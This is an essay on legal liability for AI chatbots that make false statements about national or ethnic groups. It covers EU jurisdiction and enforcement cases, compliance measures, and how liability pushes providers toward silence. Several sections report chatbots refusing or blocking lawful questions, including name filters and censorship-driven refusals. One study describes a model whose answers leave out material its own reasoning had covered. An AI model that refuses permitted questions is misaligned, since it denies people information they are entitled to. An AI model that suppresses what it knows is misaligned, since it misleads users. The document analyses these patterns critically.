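In April 2017, a regional newspaper in Regensburg, Germany, published an online article about a Jewish Holocaust survivor whose sister "was murdered in the Polish extermination camp of Treblinka". Nazi Germany ran Treblinka, in occupied Poland. The Polish consulate in Munich complained, and the newspaper corrected the phrase within hours. A Polish survivor of Auschwitz still sued the publisher in Warsaw, where he lived, over the injury to his national identity and dignity. According to Bobek (2021), who advised the EU's Court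 of Justice on the case, Polish courts appear to treat both as personal rights, along with respect for the truth about the nation's history.

Under EU law, a claimant must normally sue in the country where the defendant is based. But the victim of an online attack on their reputation or dignity can sue for all the harm in the country where they have their "centre of interests", which is usually their home country. In *Mittelbayerischer Verlag KG v SM* (2021), the Court of Justice held that this exception applies only if the content identifies the claimant, directly or indirectly, as an individual. Belonging to a "vast identifiable group" such as a nation is not enough. A publisher can find out where the people it writes about live, but members of a nation may live in any EU country, so the publisher could not predict where they might sue.

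The result resembles the small-group rule in defamation, but it arises before any court considers whether the claimant has been wronged. Polish law gave the survivor a right that English law would not have given him, but he still could not sue at home for all the harm.

The Court of Justice's reasoning suits a regional newspaper better than a chatbot. The Regensburg publisher wrote only in German, mainly for readers in part of Bavaria. A provider that sells subscriptions in Warsaw and answers questions in Polish could easily foresee being sued in Poland. The Warsaw judges had asked whether the language and the intended audience mattered, but the Court of Justice based its answer on whether the article identified the claimant.

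LG Hamburg found that it could hear the Campact case because Grok had replied in German, under a German-language post, to German users. That approach would help a people that complains about answers in its own language. But the judges also mentioned that the post was about a German association, so a German audience alone might not have been enough. They relied on German case law, and national rules generally decide where a claimant can sue a company based outside the EU.

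#### Associations have a better chance

A June 2026 ruling gives groups more hope. The German television series *Unsere Mütter, unsere Väter* portrayed soldiers of the Home Army, Poland's wartime resistance, as antisemitic. According to IRIS, a legal newsletter, a former soldier and a veterans' association brought a case in Poland against the broadcaster ZDF and its co-producer. The Court of Justice held that the soldier could not claim for all the harm in Polish courts, because the series did not identify him. The association could do so for the online version if the series specifically targeted the Home Army, because the association's main purpose is to defend the Home Army's dignity and memory. According to the court's press release, *The Court of Justice provides guidance on the rules of jurisdiction* (2026), different rules apply to the television broadcasts.

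Marola (2026), in *The CJEU Rules in Idziski*, finds this distinction hard to justify. Associations in different countries might defend the same group, and a publisher could not predict where they would sue any better than it could predict where individuals would.

A Tarevi association could try to use the ruling. By most estimates the Home Army had more than 300,000 members at its peak, about as many as there are Tarevi, so the size of the group alone should not prevent this. But a court might treat the Tarevi differently because they were born into their group, whereas Home Army members joined theirs.

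A Tarevi without an association can sue where the provider is based, which is often Dublin because several American providers serve Europe through Irish companies. She could also sue in her own country for the harm that occurred there, if its law recognises her claim. But as Marola explains, a court that can rule only on local harm cannot order a correction of online content, because the Court of Justice treats a correction as indivisible. She could therefore seek money at home, but not a correction, which would help the Tarevi most.

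### Taking a judgment to another country

Courts in EU countries normally enforce each other's civil judgments without reconsidering the case. They can refuse if enforcement would clearly violate their own country's public policy, which includes its basic constitutional rights.

#### The apology that Germany would not enforce

In July 2013, ZDF announced a documentary on its website, calling Majdanek and Auschwitz "Polish extermination camps". It corrected the text four days later, on the day the Polish embassy complained. Karol Tendera, a Polish survivor of Auschwitz, also complained, and ZDF apologised to him in two letters. He sued in Poland anyway. In 2016, the Kraków appeal court ordered ZDF to publish an apology on its home page for a month, in bold type inside a frame. ZDF had to express regret for wording that falsified the history of the Polish people and apologise for violating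 Tendera's national identity and dignity.

ZDF published the text but only linked to it from its home page, according to Ruehl's *German Supreme Court refuses to enforce Polish judgment* (2018). Tendera asked the German courts to enforce the order, and two of them agreed, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice reversed their decisions in *Deutsche Vernichtungslager in Polen* (2018).

The federal judges stressed that ZDF had no right to claim that Poles ran the camps, but they objected to the apology it had been ordered to publish. Whether a careless phrase "falsifies history" or violates someone's dignity is a matter of opinion rather than a provable fact, and the German constitution protects people from having to publish another person's opinion as their own. The judges also considered the order disproportionate because ZDF had already corrected the text and apologised.

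In the comments below Ruehl's article, the legal scholar Burkhard Hess argued that the court could have let ZDF present the text as the Polish court's words. Another scholar, Adrian Briggs, replied that a court must either enforce or refuse the judgment it has, and can't enforce a slightly different one. Tendera died in 2019. Two years later his son took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, according to Notes from Poland's *Son of Auschwitz survivor takes Germany to human rights court* (2021).

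The Home Army veterans could face the same problem. *Appeal court decides on obligation for ZDF and UFA Fiction* (Kaiser, 2021) reports that the Kraków appeal court upheld an order for a public apology on German as well as Polish channels but quashed the compensation.

A Tarevi claimant who may need to enforce a judgment in Germany should therefore ask for a factual correction, such as "The Tarevi did not murder four hundred villagers at Sarn Bridge." German law allows courts to order corrections of false facts. An apology might mean more to the Tarevi, but it would be much harder to enforce.

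#### How much money is too much?

Spanish courts ordered the publisher of *Le Monde* and one of its journalists to pay €390,000 to Real Madrid and €33,000 to a member of the club's medical staff. The newspaper had linked the club to a doctor at the centre of a cycling doping scandal. In 2020, the Paris appeal court refused to enforce the awards because they would deter journalists from reporting on matters of public interest, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) recounts.

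The Court of Justice ruled in October 2024 that a country can refuse to enforce an award that would manifestly violate press freedom. But the country's courts may not retry the case, and if only part of the award is excessive, they must enforce the rest. *French Supreme Court Rules after Preliminary Ruling* (Marchadier, 2025) reports that in May 2025, France's Court of Cassation found that Paris judges had gone too far in reviewing a Spanish decision and overturned their refusal to enforce it.

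An AI provider therefore could not use enforcement proceedings to reargue what happened at Sarn Bridge. It could argue that the damages were excessive, especially if they came to several hundred euros for each of 300,000 Tarevi. A court might also doubt that a chatbot deserves the same protection as a newspaper.

#### The American barrier

Foreign speech judgments are much harder to enforce in the United States. In 2005, a Saudi businessman won a libel judgment in London against the American author Rachel Ehrenfeld, although only 23 copies of her book had reached England. Congress responded with the SPEECH Act of 2010, which bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected free speech at least as well as American law does, or the claimant would have won in an American court. If the defendant is an online service, the judgment must also be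 consistent with Section 230.

A judgment for the Tarevi as a people would almost certainly fail this test, because American law does not let a people sue for defamation. The act also covers "similar" claims about false and damaging speech, which might include some civil vilification claims. It does not cover criminal or regulatory fines, but American courts traditionally refuse to collect those for other countries.

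*Yahoo v. LICRA* shows that an unenforceable order can still have some effect. In 2000, a Paris judge ordered Yahoo to stop users in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia or pay 100,000 francs a day. The claimants included LICRA, an anti-racism association. Experts had told the judge that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and perhaps 90% if it also asked users to declare their nationality. An American judge declared the order unenforceable in 2001. An appeals court dismissed Yahoo's case in 2006, though no majority of its judges agreed on a reason. By then, Yahoo had banned most Nazi items from its auctions worldwide, but it denied doing so because of the French order.

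Criminal investigators need foreign help before a ruling, to gather evidence. Petrequin (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk* that in April the US Justice Department refused to help with the French inquiry into X, which covers Grok's Auschwitz post among other matters. In a letter, the department accused France of misusing its justice system to interfere with an American business. The best evidence of intent, such as internal test results and instructions to Grok, is probably in the United States.

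European authorities still have power over companies that do business in Europe. A provider with European subsidiaries, customers and bank accounts has good reason to obey a European court, even if an American court would not enforce its ruling, but a provider with none of these can largely ignore the ruling.

### What a provider can do to comply

A newspaper can obey an order by deleting an article, but a language model generates the accusation in output B anew each time, so engineers have no stored copy to delete. Providers can make the accusation less likely in several ways.

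| Measure | How it works | How the accusation can return |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Software checks each answer for certain words, or a second model checks its meaning | A word filter misses paraphrases, and a model that checks meaning makes mistakes |
| Instruction | The provider tells the model, in its system prompt, not to make the claim | The model does not always obey, and businesses that build on it may write their own instructions |
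| Reliable source | The system gives the model a trustworthy account when a user asks about Sarn Bridge | The system may not recognise an indirect question |
| Further training | Engineers train the model on correct answers | The correction may not carry over to other languages or to the next model |
| Blocking by country | The system withholds the answer from users in one country | Users elsewhere still receive it, and some users hide their location |

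A provider could also train a new model without the websites that accuse the Tarevi. That would cost far more, and it would not help if the model had made up the accusation by association, since there would be no source to remove.

Combining these measures should work better than relying on one, but no combination can guarantee success, because users can ask about Sarn Bridge in more ways than engineers can test. If engineers ask 3,000 varied questions and never see the accusation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million similar questions would produce about a thousand accusations.

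### The Munich order and its penalties

LG München I granted its injunction even though the AI Overview had already changed. Google objected that the order was too vague because it did not specify the search terms. The judges replied that the order was precise enough because it reproduced the overviews and listed the banned claims. Google therefore has to stop showing those claims, whichever search produces them. The judges also refused to limit the order to Germany, so blocking the text only for German users would not be enough.

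German courts extend injunctions to statements with the same core meaning as the banned one, so a reworded statement may still breach the order. If a court banned output B, an answer that "Tarevi militias killed hundreds near Sarn" would probably breach the order. An answer that "some locals blame the Tarevi" would be harder to judge.

The Hamburg and Munich orders both carry a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. If the company does not pay, the court can order detention instead, and in the Munich case members of Google's management would be detained. One fine is trivial for a large provider, although thousands could add up to a large sum. But German courts can treat repeated breaches as a single breach, the claimant has to prove each one, and the money goes to the state.

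A fine also requires fault, meaning at least negligence, so an absolute ban is less harsh than it looks. A provider that took every reasonable precaution should not be fined for a stray repetition, but one that only filtered the word "Tarevi" might be.

### Could a court set a maximum error rate?

Under an ordinary injunction, the parties could argue after each breach about whether the provider had taken enough care. A court could avoid some of these disputes by setting a maximum rate at which the provider's system may repeat the accusation. Neither German court did this. China's 90% standard for chatbots comes closer, but it is not a remedy for a particular falsehood.

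The order would have to define the accusation by its meaning and name an independent expert to test for it in several languages. The expert should keep some questions secret so that the provider cannot train the model on them, and repeat the test after every major update. Like China's standard, the test should also include ordinary questions that the model must answer, in this case about Tarevi history.

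The court would also have to decide who bears the risk of an unlucky sample. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the expert asks 10,000 independent questions. A model exactly at the limit would produce ten accusations on average.

- If the provider must prove with 95% confidence that its model is below the limit, it passes only with four accusations or fewer. A model with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail 56% of the time.
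- If the claimant must prove with the same confidence that the model is above the limit, the provider fails only with 16 accusations or more. A model with a true rate of 0.15% would pass 57% of the time.

A larger sample makes both kinds of mistake less common. Once a claimant proves that the error is systematic, it seems fair to put the burden on the provider, which can test its own model more cheaply than anyone else.

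A judge may be reluctant to sign an order that allows a thousand false accusations in every million answers. The court could keep an absolute ban for public posts, where a single output can reach a million people, and set a maximum rate for private answers. A maximum rate would suit output C especially well, because a wrong date matters mainly when the model keeps repeating it, and anyone can check whether an answer gives 1920 or 1991. It would suit output A less well because experts may disagree about when a softened account of the Rwandan genocide becomes a denial.

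### When anyone can download the model

All these orders depend on the provider controlling the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Mistral-7B, which Ortu and colleagues tested, is an open-weight model of this kind. Copies run without any connection to the developer, who cannot correct them and may not know who has them.

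A court could order the developer to stop distributing the faulty version and publish a corrected one, but people who already have a copy would not have to switch. The court could also order a website that hosts the model to take it down. That would be drastic because the model has many lawful uses, and it is doubtful whether a model is illegal merely because it can produce a false accusation.

The companies that offer the model to users are more practical targets. They can add filters, instructions and reliable sources, even if they cannot afford to retrain it. But an injunction normally binds only the parties, so if a hundred companies use the same model, the Tarevi may have to sue each one separately. There is no company to sue when someone runs a copy on her own laptop for private use.

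Some of these companies would be easier to sue than the developer. If a Polish firm builds a history tutor on an American open-weight model, Polish courts have power over the firm and its assets, and the SPEECH Act does not protect the firm from those courts. The developer could still help by publishing a notice of the error alongside the model. A firm that had seen the notice and kept using the faulty version unchanged would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

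## How would liability change what AI developers do?

Although few providers will face an order like the ones in Hamburg and Munich, the risk of a claim can change a company's behaviour long before a court rules. Supporters of liability expect providers to make their answers more accurate, but providers could also answer fewer questions.

### Accuracy or silence

The economic case for liability is that it makes AI providers pay for harm that otherwise falls on other people. If a chatbot falsely states that the Tarevi committed a massacre, the Tarevi are harmed, but few of them are customers, so the provider loses almost nothing and has little financial reason to hire a historian. If the provider had to pay for the harm, it would spend money on accuracy as long as each extra dollar saved more than a dollar in claims.

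But a provider can also avoid claims by refusing to answer, which is often cheaper. Let *v* be what an answer about the Tarevi is worth to the provider, *q* the share of answers that contain the false accusation, *d* the chance that such an error leads to a claim, and *L* the cost of a claim. Answering pays only if

*v* > *q* × *d* × *L*.

Suppose an answer is worth a tenth of a cent, one answer in 1,000 contains the accusation, one such error in 10,000 leads to a claim, and a claim costs $250,000. The expected legal cost of each answer is

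0.001 × 0.0001 × $250,000 = $0.025,

or 25 times what the answer is worth, so the provider refuses. If its engineers cut the error rate to one in 50,000 (0.00002), the expected cost falls to $0.0005 and the provider answers.

The provider might not pay to lower its error rate, though. Suppose users will ask a million of these questions. A provider that had to answer them all would save $24,500 in legal costs by lowering the rate, so it would spend $10,000 on historians and testing to do it. A provider that can refuse to answer would gain only the $500 profit on the answers, so it would not spend the $10,000.

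An accurate answer may be worth far more than a tenth of a cent to the pupil who asked, but the provider isn't paid for most of that value. If it must also pay for the harm its wrong answers do, it will refuse some questions even though answering them would do more good than harm.

Real companies have more options than this. Refusals annoy customers, and a provider can give a vague answer instead. Henderson and colleagues expect some providers to build systems that say only positive things about people, or to add warnings instead of improving accuracy. Systems that only praise would handle history poorly, because a chatbot that never mentioned a crime by any group could not explain who killed the Tutsi in 1994.

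### Why small peoples may be refused first

Most of the $10,000 is a fixed cost, because the historians do the same work however many people ask. If users ask 100 million questions about a large nation, the same improvement is worth $50,000, so the provider makes it. The break-even point is 20 million questions, and few small peoples will ever be asked about that often. Answers about small peoples also start with higher error rates.

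Each language adds to the cost, since a correction in English may not carry over to others. In the 2023 audit by Makhortykh and colleagues, no more than about 30% of the Ukrainian answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat were accurate, apparently because it had trouble interpreting some of the questions. Ukrainian has tens of millions of speakers. Tarevi has 300,000, and a provider that had to justify the expense of testing in it would find it easier to block questions on the subject.

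However, a people with no association and no lawyers rarely sues. If only one error in a million leads to a claim, the expected legal cost in the example falls to $0.00025 per answer, and the provider keeps answering without correcting its errors. Liability could therefore lead to accurate answers about large nations, refusals to answer questions about small peoples that are organised enough to sue, and uncorrected errors about the rest.

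### How often chatbots refuse already

Over-refusal, in which a model declines questions it could answer accurately and lawfully, was common before anyone had won a case over a statement about a people. The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023), an early think-tank survey, asked chatbots for the main arguments behind various controversial statements. Most refused more than 40% of the time. The same group's *That Violates My Policies* (2025) found that some models had become more open by April 2025. Competition and criticism probably explain this better than any change in the law.

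Companies under the same law still differ a good deal in how often their models refuse political questions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models such questions along with a short biography of the user. On the first attempt, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%. Both companies are American, so legal risk alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Two of Meta's Llama models refused most often on Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine, and rarely on climate, healthcare or gun control. Three of the four most refused topics concern particular peoples.

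Some refusals look like technical faults. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) reports that only 95 of 37,500 queries returned errors, but 67 of those were about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, all from two models by the French company Mistral. It says further study would be needed to confirm a pattern.

Refusing to answer reduces false statements. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) tested ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share they answered by repeating a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, links both changes to the spread of live web search. But the remaining share, which they answered without repeating the falsehood, also rose, from 51% to 65%. Whether users were better off depends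 on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

The effect of liability also depends on where users go after a chatbot refuses to answer. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, compared how often chatbots failed to challenge false narratives with how often search engines returned a first page whose relevant links were all false. The chatbots failed less often. A pupil whose chatbot won't discuss Sarn Bridge may end up on a nationalist website.

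### The names ChatGPT would not say

In early 2023, ChatGPT falsely told users that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. He had actually exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue and gave OpenAI a 28-day deadline, and in April it agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) found that the filter stopped ChatGPT whenever his name came up, so it also kept users from getting the true account of what he had done.

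The law professor Jonathan Turley had the same experience without suing or threatening to sue. ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. He wrote about it publicly in April 2023, and says OpenAI never contacted him. Turley (2024) says in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that for more than a year, people who researched his name on ChatGPT got an error message. ChatGPT also stopped responding when it reached the name of Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection official who had apparently asked OpenAI to delete his data. But it still discussed Mark Walters, who did sue OpenAI.

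OpenAI did not explain the list to Ars Technica, so any account of its reasons is partly guesswork. The headline of Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* calls the filters a way "to avoid nuisance threats", which fits Hood's case and Scorza's but not Turley's. The filters covered only the consumer app, so developers who used the same models directly could still get answers about all these people, presumably including the false answers.

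Even a filter on one man's name affects other people, and a filter on "Tarevi" would affect 300,000. For a time, ChatGPT also stopped responding when it reached the name "David Mayer", which OpenAI called a glitch. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list.

### Google's retreats and Meta's settlement

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini posted images it had made of people of colour as German soldiers of the Second World War. Makhortykh and colleagues cite these images as an example of misrepresenting groups in history. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people. Google said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for cases where that made no sense, and that the model had also become too cautious. It brought the feature back that August with a newer model,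 and no court or regulator had ordered either step.

Google also limited what Gemini would say about elections, and sent users to its search engine instead. It confirmed the limits for India in March 2024, shortly after an Indian minister had accused Gemini of breaking the law with an answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The accusation may not have been the cause, because Google had announced similar limits the previous December as a precaution before a year of many elections. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Gemini's consumer version still refused questions about political figures clearly more often overall than comparable systems, and attributed this to its safety filters.

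Meta responded differently to a lawsuit from Robby Starbuck, who later sued Google. In August 2024, Starbuck discovered that Meta's chatbot was falsely saying he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol, as Fortune (2025) reports. He sued in April 2025 for $5 million. The settlement that August made him an adviser to Meta on political bias and on reducing false answers, according to Duffy's *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*. In a joint statement, Meta and Starbuck said that Meta had made "tremendous strides" in accuracy since he raised the problem. They gave no accuracy figures, and Meta would not discuss any payment.

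This is the best sign that a legal claim can lead to work on accuracy, but the claim was not the only pressure on Meta. President Trump had signed his order against "woke AI" the month before, and Starbuck had used online campaigns to get large companies to change their policies. If a Tarevi association had brought the same evidence but had no following, Meta might have only added a name filter.

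The filter on Hood's name followed a legal threat, and Google's suspension of images followed bad publicity. In both cases, the company first responded by switching something off. Developers already respond this way, but liability could make refusals more frequent and longer-lasting, because legal risk remains after news coverage ends.

### What China's rules appear to have done

China offers the closest thing to a large-scale test of how liability affects AI developers. Its rules make providers responsible for prohibited content, and in the first two years of those rules, providers faced much less pressure over refusing too often than over producing such content.

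Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the questions, and the other five refused between 0% and 2.8%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so it doesn't just reflect weaker technology. Among the Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least often, and the version tested was released before the rules took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu caution that this doesn't prove the rules caused the difference, partly because ChatGLM was developed at a university.

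More direct evidence comes from the Chinese regulator's account of a 2025 campaign, which Pan and Xu cite. According to the regulator, the company 360 improved its system for blocking politically sensitive content, and the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources.

The rules may also have made answers less accurate. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in custody, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription nearby praises Mao Zedong.

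Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 about 646 topics on which Chinese authorities had censored articles. The model gave no reply on 1.9% of them. On another 11.1%, its written reasoning mentioned the topic but its answer used none of the topic's key words. Better training data would not have helped in those cases, because the model had already produced the material it left out. Historical events were one of the three most suppressed categories, though the sample included only 19 such topics.

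Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of requests about China and 24% of those about a foreign country. They also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, although the state seems to fear organising most. Three of the four could reliably tell criticism from organising when asked. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies make their models refuse too much because the law punishes them only for allowing too much. They add that safety training or the training data might also explain these refusals.

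American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none about the foreign country, so Chinese law can't be the whole explanation. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) found that commercial models described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English, which suggests that learning from state media is another cause.

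These restrictions can spread to other models and countries. Ko cites research in which DeepSeek-R1's refusals carried over to models trained on its outputs. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, looked at models' reluctance to criticise restrictive leaders. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, the board could not determine the cause but suggested that companies might have weighed "risks and liabilities". If so, a strict law in Tarevia's northern neighbour could affect what a pupil in Ohio learns about Sarn Bridge.

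### Comparing legal designs

Laws that hold providers responsible for errors about peoples could be designed differently from China's, and each design would give providers different incentives.

| Design | Effect on the provider's calculation | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for every member of the group | One claim can cost millions | Refuse questions about the group |
| Fines for false answers | Errors are costly where a regulator is watching | Refuse the topics it watches |
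| Liability only after notice | An error costs nothing until someone complains | Wait, then block the topic |
| Duty to correct | A claim costs little if the provider acts on it | Correct the answer, or block it if the law allows |
| Published accuracy audits | Errors cost reputation and perhaps contracts | Improve whatever the audit measures |
| Protection for meeting a standard | Claims cost little once the provider complies | Meet the standard and stop there |

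Damages for a whole people raise *L* so far that almost no achievable error rate would make answering worthwhile. Fines work better if they punish a provider for failing to test and improve its model, as under the duty of truth that Wachter and colleagues propose, because the provider could then avoid them without refusing to answer.

If providers are liable only after notice, they can answer freely until someone reports a problem, but this makes complaints powerful. Henderson and colleagues point out that people have abused the similar system for removing copyrighted material, and that someone could use a false allegation of defamation to get true statements removed. A complaint should therefore have to include evidence.

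A duty to correct gives providers the best incentives, provided that silence does not count as a correction. If each justified complaint costs the provider $2,000 instead of $250,000, the expected cost in the example falls to $0.0002 per answer, and the provider can afford to answer even before it improves the model. A provider that ignored the complaint could face larger penalties. This duty would suit output C, where the correction is a single date, and output B almost as well. Output A is harder, because a provider could replace the denial with an evasive answer. American courts might also object to a law that made a company answer.

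Audits avoid that objection if they only report what models do. They should list refusals next to errors for each group and language, because a model can make fewer errors by refusing to answer. Judged on errors alone, the chatbots NewsGuard tested looked better in 2024, when they declined almost a third of the questions. Audits should also count evasive answers, which a count of outright refusals would miss. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models deflected in 23% of their Chinese-language answers but only 2% of their English ones.

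Henderson and colleagues favour holding a company liable only if it had not used standard methods to reduce false statements, regardless of what it knew or intended. Companies would then have no legal reason to avoid testing their models. A standard for errors about peoples would also need to limit refusals and be revised regularly, because a company that has met it has no legal reason to do more.

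### Who gets the attention

Someone has to choose which groups an audit or a standard covers, and well-organised groups will lobby hardest. Models already protect some groups more than others. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models 800 hostile requests, such as one for an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs, and changed only the group. Among religions, the models refused most often to attack Jews and Muslims. Among nationalities, they refused most consistently to attack Mexicans, and least consistently to attack Americans, Canadians and the French.

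That may reflect who suffers most from such attacks. Influence alone doesn't explain it, since some models also protected Ethiopians and Congolese more than most. But the test included only the three most populous countries in each region, so even a study of unequal protection left out every small nation. An auditor could reduce this problem by choosing some groups at random and not announcing them in advance. A provider that did not know whether the Tarevi were on the list would have to improve its answers about small peoples generally.

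The companies are also well organised. Dickinson argues that large technology firms tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them, because they have much at stake while each member of the public has little. The resulting rules protect established firms, and new firms move into subjects with less legal risk. A provider with a large legal department might welcome an expensive standard that its smaller rivals could not meet.

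The cost of testing is easy to underestimate. Testing what a model says about 200 groups in 20 languages, with 1,000 questions for each combination, produces four million answers. Having people read only 1% of them, at $2 each, costs $80,000. Google could easily afford that, but it might put a five-person company out of business. A country that requires prior approval can still have many AI services. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* reports that 611 had completed China's compulsory registration by November 2025, though nobody counts the companies that never applied.

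This matters for small peoples because the firm most likely to build a good history tutor in the Tarevi language is small, and a single $250,000 claim could close it. Exempting small firms would leave their errors uncorrected. It would be better to make large providers pay for the audits and publish the results for each model, and to make every firm act on documented complaints. The five-person company could then look up how its chosen model performs on Tarevi history and add a reliable account of Sarn Bridge. A court should expect about that much of it.
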